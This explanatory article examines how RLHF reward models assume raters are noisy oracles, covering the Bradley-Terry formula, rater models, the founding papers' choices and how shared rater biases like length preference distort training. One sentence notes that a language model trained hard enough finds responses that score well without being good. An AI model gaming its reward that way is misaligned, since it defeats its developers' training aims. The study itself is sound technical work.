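# Why language-model reward models treat human raters as noisy oracles

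## Reward models and the raters behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down in advance what makes an answer good, but people can often pick the better of two answers. Raters, whom papers also call labelers, annotators or teachers, make these comparisons. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

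To learn about quality from a rater's choice, developers have to assume something about how the choice depends on quality. They generally assume that the rater can tell how good each response is but occasionally makes a random mistake.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it follows instructions. Then they collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely.

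Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, describe one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers the longer answer, which is more up to date, more cautious and more polite. The training data includes only the prompt, the two responses and which one won, so it does not record which of these features moved the rater.

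The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a small new layer, so that it turns a prompt and a response into one number. Developers need it because people could not judge every response that the language model writes during training. In the last step, developers train the language model to maximise the average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number τ, for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model. They include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained hard enough will find responses that score well without being good. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but keep the same assumption about raters, as Sun (2024) points out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

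### The Bradley-Terry formula

That assumption takes the form of an equation that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, raters should choose A 73% of the time. That rises to 88% with a 2-point gap and 98% with a 4-point gap.

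Developers fit the scores by minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores response A 1 point higher than response B, which means it gives A about a 0.73 probability of being chosen and B about 0.27. The loss is 0.31 if a rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel at a gap of 1, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73.

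The size of the gap between two responses' rewards comes entirely from how often raters contradict one another. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a rater who never errs reveals which response is better but not by how much, while a rater who sometimes mixes up responses of similar value reveals that their values are similar. This kind of reward model therefore depends on raters being noisy in the particular way that the formula describes.

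Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a practical defect, because developers cannot set a threshold above which a response is good enough.

### What makes a rater a noisy oracle

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple model of how a rater chooses. Every response has a true quality, u. The rater perceives that quality plus a new random error for each response, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with one long tail) of fixed width, the probability of each choice is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. A rater who fits this model is a noisy oracle, and the model has three parts that can fail separately.

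Treating raters as noisy oracles assumes that each response has one true score, the same for every rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Raters can be wrong about a fact or about what the designers want, but when two raters with authority disagree about how blunt a model should be, it is hard to say what either of them would be mistaken about.

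The rater also has full access to that score. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) formally assumes that every item has a utility that the teachers can observe but the learning system cannot. A rater with full access can make careless mistakes but cannot be fooled. If a response contains a false claim that sounds right, the falsehood lowers its true score, and the score the noisy oracle perceives falls by the same amount, plus or minus random error.

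Finally, the errors are independent. One rater's error on a comparison doesn't predict the next rater's, and errors are unrelated to features of the responses such as length or tone. Raters also pick the worse response less often as the gap in quality grows, because it takes a larger error to reverse the ranking.

Disagreement among raters does not refute the noisy-oracle assumption. Freedman and colleagues note that three of the best-known RLHF papers treat all feedback as coming from a single teacher, although annotators and researchers in them disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Two identical noisy oracles would disagree at the same rates if the typical gap in reward between responses were between 1.1 and 1.9 points. Detecting a failure of the assumption requires checking which comparisons raters get wrong and whether they tend to get the same ones wrong.

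A developer can use the formula without believing that raters are noisy oracles, by treating the scores as a summary of how people vote and claiming nothing about quality. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with his textbook, lists some of what goes into such a score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen. In the last step of the pipeline, however, developers train the language model to raise the score as far as the penalty allows, which makes sense only if a higher score means a better response. They are then treating raters as noisy oracles, whatever they privately believe.

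### The rationality parameter, and why it disappears

Outside language modelling, researchers usually write the formula with one more symbol:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))).

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly a difference in quality affects the rater's choice. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the better response approaches 1. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in physics with the same form. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), this is the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The paper derives it from axioms, one of which is that adding an irrelevant option should not change the relative appeal of the others. The derivation justifies the formula as a design choice but doesn't show that people judge this way. The formula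 is also convenient, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies it to any feedback that can be described as picking, more or less well, the most rewarding option from a set.

Work on RLHF for language models now mostly omits β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several well-known papers leave β out and so implicitly set it to 1. These include the 2017 paper on which RLHF for language models builds.

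If all raters share one β, omitting it does not harm the fit. Define a new score r(A) = β × u(A). Then β × (u(A) − u(B)) equals r(A) − r(B), so β becomes part of the scale of the scores. Raters with β = 2 judging a quality gap of 1 have the same 88% chance of preferring the better answer as raters with β = 1 judging a gap of 2, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from any number of comparisons. β does matter in the final step of training, where maximising β × u minus τ times the penalty has the same solution as maximising u minus τ/β times the penalty. A developer who tunes τ by trial and error therefore compensates for β without estimating it.

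This works only if the scale of the scores is free to vary. Ghosal and colleagues infer rewards from a fixed, finite set of candidates, so the scale cannot vary, and they find that assuming too high a β seriously harms the inference.

The raters must also share the same β. If half the labels come from careful raters with β = 2 and half from hurried ones with β = 0.5, fitting a single Bradley-Terry formula to the pooled choices turns true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 into estimates of about 1.1, 1.8 and 2.8. The order stays the same if every comparison draws on the same mix of raters, but rescaling the estimates cannot recover the true gaps. Freedman and colleagues cite a general proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that a single Boltzmann-rational rater cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

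### A ladder of rater models

A rater model is an explicit account of how a rater's choices depart from true quality. These models range from ones with no adjustable parameters to ones that try to represent the rater's thinking, so it helps to order them by complexity.

| Rater model | Probability that the rater prefers A to B | What developers must know about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | σ(r(A) − r(B)) | Nothing |
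| Constant error rate | (1 − ε) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + ε × σ(r(B) − r(A)) | One error rate, ε, for the whole pool |
| One β per rater | σ(β(k) × (u(A) − u(B))) for rater k | Who gave each label, and how noisy that person is compared with the others |
| Item-dependent β | σ(β(x, A, B) × (u(A) − u(B))) for prompt x | How hard each comparison is to judge |
| Cognitive model | No standard formula | What the rater believes, attends to and favours |

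The constant error rate, ε, covers slips unrelated to difficulty, such as clicking the wrong button. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, includes several kinds of simulated rater. One always judges correctly. Another follows the formula with β = 1, so it rarely errs when the gap is wide. A third reverses the correct answer in 10% of cases, however obvious the comparison. Rescaling the scores cannot account for this last kind of error, because the probability of a correct choice never rises above 90%. Adding ε also limits the harm a mistaken label can do. If A leads by 6 points and a rater picks B, the loss is 6.0 without ε and 2.3 with ε at 10%. The 2017 paper's choice model included a constant term of this kind.

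Giving each rater a separate β adds only one number per person, but developers have to find that number. Barnett and colleagues assume they already know it. Ghosal and colleagues measure it by telling a person which reward to aim for, collecting 20 answers, and choosing the β that makes those answers most probable. For language, this would require comparisons with a known right answer, which are available for arithmetic but rare for poems. Developers could also estimate each β from ordinary labels, provided that they record who gave each label and that raters judge overlapping material. This would reveal only the ratios between raters' βs, because doubling every β and halving every quality score leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

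Some prompts are harder to judge than others for all raters. Sun compares the usual practice to running one rating system for chess, Go and poker together. He gives each response a reward R and a variation V, which represents how hard the response is to evaluate, and divides the difference in rewards by √((V(A)² + V(B)²) / 2) before applying σ. If every V is 1, this is the standard loss. Sun suggests that developers could learn V from the data, but this is difficult. If 62% of raters prefer A, the two responses may be close in quality, or far apart and difficult to judge. Asking another thousand raters about the same pair does not help, because their answers determine only the product of β and the gap. The model would have to learn what makes a comparison hard from other prompts, and Sun notes that typical RLHF data has about as many responses as comparisons.

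In every model so far, a rater is at least as likely to pick the better response as the worse one. A cognitive model drops that guarantee because it represents how the rater judges, including what the rater knows, which parts of a response get attention, and which shortcuts replace careful reading. *B-Pref* contains a very small part of such a model, a simulated rater who watches clips of robot behaviour and gives less weight to earlier events. At its setting of 0.9 per time step, an event ten steps before the end counts for about a third of its real value. With text, a rater might mistake length for thoroughness. Suppose A is better by 1 point, but B's extra paragraphs are worth 1.5 points to this rater. With β = 1, the rater picks A only 38% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many such raters will learn to reward length.

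Ghosal and colleagues give a reason not to model raters in this much detail. In their simulations and a user study, a noisily rational model with a fitted β improved on the default even when the person's behaviour was systematically biased. The improvement seems to come mostly from a low β, which keeps the learner from trusting bad labels too much. But fitting β cannot reverse a preference. If a rater picks the better response 38% of the time, no β above zero can reproduce that rate, and a β of zero ignores the labels.

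Language-model developers have nevertheless kept to simple models of the rater. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still attributes most preference tuning to Bradley-Terry models, with fixed noise and no term for the rater. Mathematical difficulty is hardly the reason, since a separate β for each rater adds only one multiplication to a formula developers already use. So why did they build their pipelines on the assumption that raters see the truth and err only by chance?

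## The choice model in the founding papers

Paul Christiano and his co-authors carried the Bradley-Terry formula from simulated robots to language models in four papers published between 2017 and 2022. In the first, they corrected the formula for human error. In the other three, they left out the correction and gave no reason where they defined the loss.

### Raters watching robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using human judgments instead of programmed rewards. A rater watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. "Equal" counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that raters could not compare. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of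 a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula converted the two clips' scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other.

The researchers introduced this as an assumption about people and treated the reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They cited Bradley and Terry, and described the formula as a special case of a choice rule from the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They also compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In that analogy, the clips are the players and the rater's choice is the result of the game. The Elo system has no term for a judge, because chess games don't need one to decide the result.

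The algorithm they actually ran had such a term, though a very simple one. It assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05.

The 0.05 is there because a random answer favours A half the time. At a gap of 2 points, the probability of choosing the better clip falls from 88% to 84%, and it cannot exceed 95% at any gap. This is the constant-error model from the ladder above, with ε at 5%. Christiano and colleagues justified it by saying that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when the difference between clips is extreme.

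The 10% term matters most when a rater mislabels an easy comparison, such as the one with a 6-point lead in the earlier example. With the term, a training step on that wrong label pushes the two scores together only about 4% as hard as it would without it.

Leaving the term out also distorts the scores if raters do err at this rate. A plain Bradley-Terry fit would turn true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 points into about 0.9, 1.7 and 2.6, and it could not produce a gap above 2.9 between any two clips that raters compared directly. It would still rank the clips correctly, but it would score a disastrous clip only a little below a poor one.

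It is hard to say how much the error term helped in practice. Christiano and colleagues list it among several modifications that early experiments had shown to be useful, but none of the six experiments in which they removed or replaced parts of the method removes this term. These experiments also used simulated raters that always had access to the true reward, so they could not have measured how much a correction for human mistakes helps.

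On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. The researchers suggested that mistakes, inconsistency between raters, and the uneven pace at which raters worked may have contributed, but they did not separate the effects of these causes.

### Three losses for language

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Their raters chose the best of four continuations of a story, or the best of four summaries, so that each reading of the prompt yielded more information. The loss came from the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

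P(A is chosen) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)).

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With only two options, the formula is exactly Bradley-Terry. It makes no allowance for random answers, although the researchers say they follow the 2017 paper, which three of them had worked on.

Ziegler and colleagues knew their labels were noisy. When two of the researchers judged the same four samples, they picked the same one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers put the word "noise" in quotation marks and doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would solve every problem. They kept the choice model and proposed asking raters a less ambiguous question. For instance, a rater could describe what is wrong with a summary, which does not require two people to agree on the most important flaw.

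In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to comparing pairs, with the plain pairwise loss and again no error term. They credited the approach to learning to rank, a field in which engineers order search results using relevance judgments or clicks. Neither they nor Ziegler and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, Luce or Shepard. The mathematics had not changed, but it now came from a field where engineers aim for a useful ordering, which they can produce without a theory of why people click.

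Stiennon and colleagues also collected information about raters that they did not use in their loss. Raters marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the loss used only which summary won. The researchers found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than discarding them. Giving uncertain labels a smaller β would be a natural compromise between counting them in full and dropping them, though here too, low confidence can mean either that the comparison was hard to judge or that the summaries were close in quality. The researchers also gave every rater some questions from a shared pool, providing the overlap developers need to estimate a separate β for each person.

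Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons faster, they asked raters to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for 4 responses and 36 for 9, and applied the pairwise loss to each. They interpreted the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other, and made no allowance for raters' slips.

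The pairs from one ranking are not independent judgments. If a noisy oracle made three independent comparisons among three equally good responses, its answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking can never contain a cycle. If the rater perceives each response once, with one Gumbel error per response, each pair taken alone still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the pairs point towards the right scores. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 independent comparisons would. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this dependence when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses.

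The 10% term may have disappeared because it made little difference for the comparisons these researchers collected. When two responses are close in quality, assuming 10% random answers has almost the same effect as multiplying β by 0.9, and rescaling the scores can make up for that change. Ziegler and colleagues remark that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training, because the samples came from a single model. The term would still have mattered for the occasional pair with one terrible response. The researchers do not offer this explanation themselves.

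### Comparisons instead of scores

Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they report no measurement of this.

The researchers did test whether comparisons were easier to learn from than scores. In one experiment, they trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip, which a simulated rater supplied. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign. The simulated scores were perfectly consistent, so the experiment measured how hard scores were to fit and did not test how consistently people rate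 clips.

In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to score samples from 1 to 10. Such scores contain more information per label in the best case, but the researchers found it difficult to tell how well raters were doing. Two good raters often roughly agreed on the order of the samples but used the numbers differently, so the researchers had to normalise the scores. When most ratings fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training because raters adjusted to the model's changing output.

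Most of these are problems with how a person uses a scale. A developer who keeps the scores has to estimate how generous each rater is and how widely that rater spreads the numbers, which is already a small model of the rater. Comparisons make this part of the model unnecessary, because a harsh rater who gives two answers 3 and 5 and a generous one who gives them 7 and 8 would both choose the second answer.

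Evidence from machine translation weakens the claim about consistency. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested ratings and pairwise comparisons on the same 800 German-to-English translations. They had reason to worry about ratings because an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 five-star ratings by users of an e-commerce site had produced disappointing results. Sixteen university students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the translations in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

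| Measure | Ratings | Ratings, rescaled for each rater | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves on repeated items (α) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters found comparing slightly easier than rating and were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but there were too few raters for the difference in self-consistency to be statistically significant. Agreement between raters was about the same for both tasks, though slightly higher for rescaled ratings.

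Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another, using Bradley-Terry, on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning with the first model improved the translation system by 1.1 points, and with the second by 0.8 points, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Ratings had a similar lead when the researchers replaced the human raters with an automatic score, so human consistency cannot be the whole explanation. The 800 translations made only 400 pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model also had fewer items to learn from.

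The study by Kreutzer and colleagues was small, and its conditions suited ratings because it averaged many people's scores on a fixed set of translations. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the model was changing, and adjusting scores so that every rater has the same average does not help if a 7 means something different a week later. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison. The developers may well have been right to prefer comparisons for their projects, but the general claim that people compare more reliably than they rate did not hold in this study.

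Ziegler and colleagues cite the translation study as an example of learning from human evaluations but do not discuss its result on ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later objected that work on summarization and language modelling had promoted comparisons without evaluating their reliability. That goes too far, because Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five raters each and published the rate of agreement. They did not publish an agreement rate for the ratings they had abandoned. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues still used ratings, on 7-point scales, to evaluate their finished models.

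### Richer models the developers knew about

Developers knew of alternatives to the simple formula when they settled on it. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats training as a game where a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. In their version, the person can only state preferences. The researchers also thank Owain Evans, who had worked on inferring the preferences of people whose planning is biased, for reading a draft.

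In a footnote, they suggest a small cognitive model. They note that adding up the rewards in a clip amounts to assuming the rater doesn't care when things happen, and say it would also be reasonable to infer how much weight the rater gives to earlier and later events. This model is close to the forgetful rater that Lee and colleagues later simulated in *B-Pref*.

The language papers contain similar references. Ziegler and colleagues mention Nguyen and colleagues (2017), who imitated human raters of translations by distorting automatic scores with several error models. Stiennon and colleagues cite *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, but only in a passage on future kinds of feedback, such as having raters edit or explain a model's output.

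A citation or an acknowledgement is weak evidence of what researchers considered. It shows that they had come across the idea, but not whether anyone proposed a richer rater model for language or argued against one.

### The formula in 2026

Lambert's textbook still starts from the Bradley-Terry model in 2026, and it also describes variants of the model's loss. One variant subtracts a margin from the score gap inside σ when a rater expresses a strong preference, so the model must separate the two responses further to reach the same loss. This uses the kind of graded answer that Stiennon and colleagues collected but left out of their loss. Another variant fits several responses at once instead of splitting them into pairs. Both variants still give each response a single score and have no term for who judged it.

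The derivation of direct preference optimization shows how the choice model survives without a separate reward model. It starts from a result that Ziegler and colleagues had already used. Write π₀(A) for the probability that the starting language model gives to response A, and keep τ for the weight of the penalty. The best possible language model then gives A a probability π(A) proportional to π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/τ). Solving for the score gives

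r(A) = τ × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + c,

where c depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share the same c, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(τ × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − τ × log(π(B) / π₀(B))).

Developers can now fit the language model directly to the raters' choices. With τ at 0.1, the model predicts that 73% of raters prefer A once training has multiplied the odds of A over B by about 22,000. Over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that is a change of only about 5% per token. The loss used for this fit, like the plain pairwise loss, has no error term.

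Human comparisons now cover less of training than they did in 2022. In his textbook, Lambert describes preference tuning as one of three main parts of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. He also covers the use of language models as judges and as sources of preference data. In his account, preference tuning now largely handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers therefore rely on the noisy-oracle assumption most where the true quality of a response is hardest to define. Lambert notes that large companies keep much of the leading research private, so his book is better evidence for open pipelines than for closed ones.

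### Four possible reasons

These papers give the developers' reasons for choosing comparisons, but contain no argument against modelling the people who make them. Each of the four reasons below starts from something the developers wrote, but its connection to leaving out a rater model is inferred. The reason about managing raters requires the least inference, because Stiennon and colleagues responded to the labelling problems of the 2019 project by changing how they collected data.

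| Possible reason | Documented | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and scale of labelling | Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that was economical with human feedback, and Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster | A richer rater model would have required more labels than developers could afford |
| Form of the judgment | Christiano and colleagues let people do nothing but state preferences, and found them more consistent at comparing than at scoring | A choice between finished responses reveals too little to fit a model of how the rater thinks |
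| Preference for general methods | Ziegler and colleagues applied reward learning to language without building task-specific techniques | Developers felt the same reluctance about hand-built models of raters |
| Managing raters instead of modelling them | Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored raters after those in the 2019 project had rewarded the wrong qualities | Developers thought that better labels made a rater model unnecessary |

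## Random error and shared error

If raters err only at random, developers can make up for the errors by collecting more labels, without knowing why any rater made a mistake. This makes the noisy oracle a convenient assumption, though the founding papers do not set out this argument. The argument is statistically sound only if raters' mistakes are unrelated to the content of the responses.

### The price of random mistakes

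Suppose a share P of raters would choose response A over response B if nobody slipped, and each label then flips with probability ε. A label for A comes either from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and slips:

observed share for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

Subtracting one half from each side gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

As long as ε is below one half, the observed majority favours the same response as the true majority. When ε is 0.2, a true 73% preference for A shrinks to an observed 64%, which is still a majority.

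A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The uncertainty in an observed share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so if a fraction ε of labels flip, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many to be equally sure which response raters prefer. That factor is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. If 55% of raters truly prefer A, about 270 labels give a 95% chance of finding the right majority when none flip, and about 750 are needed when one in five flips.

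Nobody collects 270 labels on one pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare whole language models. The Arena data it describes had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical RLHF dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still average out mistakes because it scores responses by their features, so correct labels on similar responses outweigh a wrong label on one of them.

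Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way approaches the true rewards, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. They call each rater's error a "bias", but they assume it is random, like a noisy oracle's error. This assumption rules out a shared taste for long answers, which would push many of the errors in the same direction.

The error rate also has to be the same for every pair. Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer C and answer B is 2 points better, but B is technical and hard for raters to judge. If 30% of labels flip when raters compare B with C, and none flip when they compare A with C, raters choose A over C 73% of the time and B over C only 65% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts A 1 point above C and B about 0.6 points above it. The majority was right in both comparisons, but the reward model ranks A above B and will keep doing so unless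 someone compares the two directly.

### Order without exact scores

Random flips also shrink the gaps between scores, but Sun and colleagues argue that this does little harm. They say a reward model only needs order consistency, which means that it gives the higher score to whichever of two responses has the higher true reward. Any increasing function of the true reward has this property. Order consistency is enough for a developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The sizes of the gaps also matter in reinforcement learning, because it maximises the average score minus a penalty.

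Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is never worse than chance and does better as the gap in quality between the two responses grows. But their formal guarantee applies only if the reward model agrees with over 85% of raters' labels, and no model can do that on new comparisons if raters mislabel more than 15% of them.

Their experiments cover noisier labels. In more than 12,000 setups, they varied factors including the language model, the dataset, the number of labels and the error rate. They used an existing reward model in place of the rater, treated its scores as the truth, and added errors with the logistic formula, so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They then trained new reward models on these labels, had each one pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with the existing model.

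Bradley-Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, performance fell less with an ordinary classifier that predicts from a response alone whether it won its comparison. Reward models also improved when the stand-in compared responses to different prompts, because those responses tend to differ more in quality and wider gaps produce fewer errors. A stand-in can score a poem and a recipe on the same scale, but it is less clear that a person can. More importantly, the logistic formula generated the errors in every setup, so the experiments measure the effect of random error but cannot test whether people's errors are random.

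Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use voting theory to analyze reward models in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They show that when a dataset has one label per comparison, a response that beats all the others gets the highest score, even if the labels contain cycles. When several people label the same pair, they recommend recording only the majority's choice. These results guarantee only that the reward model follows the labels. If most raters prefer the worse response, the model will rank it higher, and recording only the majority's choice would make a 55% preference for it look unanimous.

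### Simulated human error in translation

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how much human-like error a translation system could tolerate. The system learned from ratings of single translations instead of comparisons. They used an automatic BLEU score in place of an expert's true rating and distorted it before giving it to the system.

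They rounded the score to a few levels, as star ratings do, and in separate runs raised it to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. They also added random noise matched to crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 sentences. Those workers disagreed so widely that a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.

With undistorted ratings, training improved German-to-English translation by 2.8 points and Chinese-to-English by 1.1. Random noise did the most damage. Noise with about a fifth of the human variance caused no loss, but noise at the full human level removed about 30% of the improvement. Rounding ratings to six or more levels did no harm, and most of the harsh and generous scales preserved at least 90% of the improvement.

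None of these distortions could make a worse translation look better on average. Noise averages out, rounding can at most produce ties, and raising every score to the same power doesn't change their order. In a footnote, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their noise depended only on a translation's score, whereas real noise probably depends on the text. They also suggest modelling individual annotators in future work.

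### A mistake that most raters share

Suppose instead that raters add 0.5 points to their judgment of a response's quality for every extra hundred words. Response B is 0.3 points worse than A but a hundred words longer, so it seems 0.2 points better, and raters choose it 55% of the time. With 100 raters, B wins a majority about 82% of the time. With 1,000 raters, that rises to 99.9%, so collecting more data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong order.

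Training then magnifies the mistake. As in the derivation of direct preference optimization, the best possible language model's odds of writing B rather than A equal the starting model's odds times e^(gap/τ), where the gap is B's score minus A's. The table assumes that the starting model writes A and B equally often, that τ is 0.1, and that developers have enough labels to fit the gap exactly.

| How raters judge | Share of raters who choose B, the worse response | Fitted score of B minus A | How often the trained model writes B |
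|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry noise only | 43% | −0.30 | 5% |
| The same, with 20% of labels flipped | 46% | −0.18 | 14% |
| The same, with a bonus for length and no flips | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |

Random flips weaken the training signal without changing its direction, but the length bonus reverses it. A 12-percentage-point difference in how raters vote becomes an 83-point difference in what the model writes.

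The raters in this example don't influence one another, and each judgment contains fresh random error, but their mistakes still line up because they have the same taste. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply similar reasoning to raters who work under stress. They assume that a rater's preferences depend on their state at the time, and that the reward model fits an average over states. If the states' effects are centred on the rater's stable preference, they average out. But if one state is common for a long period and pushes judgments in one direction, its effect survives averaging even when raters' states are independent.

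Correlation between raters also reduces the information each new label adds. If every pair of labels has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labels provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of their own. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who compare responses.

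### What agreement rates miss

Developers often judge label quality by how often raters agree. Suppose response A is 1 point better than response B, but B is 400 words longer, which is worth 2 points to raters with the length bonus. A careful rater picks A 73% of the time, and a biased rater picks B 73% of the time. Two careful raters agree 61% of the time, as do two biased raters, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

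Checking agreement can even make matters worse. A careful rater among biased colleagues agrees with each of them only 39% of the time on such pairs, so a developer who dismissed raters for low agreement would first dismiss the one who was right.

To detect a shared error, developers need a standard that does not contain it, such as a known correct answer or a judge with different tastes. Ziegler and colleagues discovered their raters' preference for summaries that copied from the source by comparing the raters' labels with their own, which worked only because the researchers did not share that preference.

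### Length, lists and jargon

Raters tend to choose longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites this finding from several preference-collection pipelines. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) confirms it but finds that the effect is modest and that length alone does not reliably separate chosen responses from rejected ones. RLHF can still greatly amplify a slight skew towards length in the preference data, as it did in work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) that *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites.

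Raters who prefer longer responses may be right, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained to summarize posts wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. When the researchers controlled for length, raters' preference for the largest model's summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only on example summaries, and even that third may reflect real improvement, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

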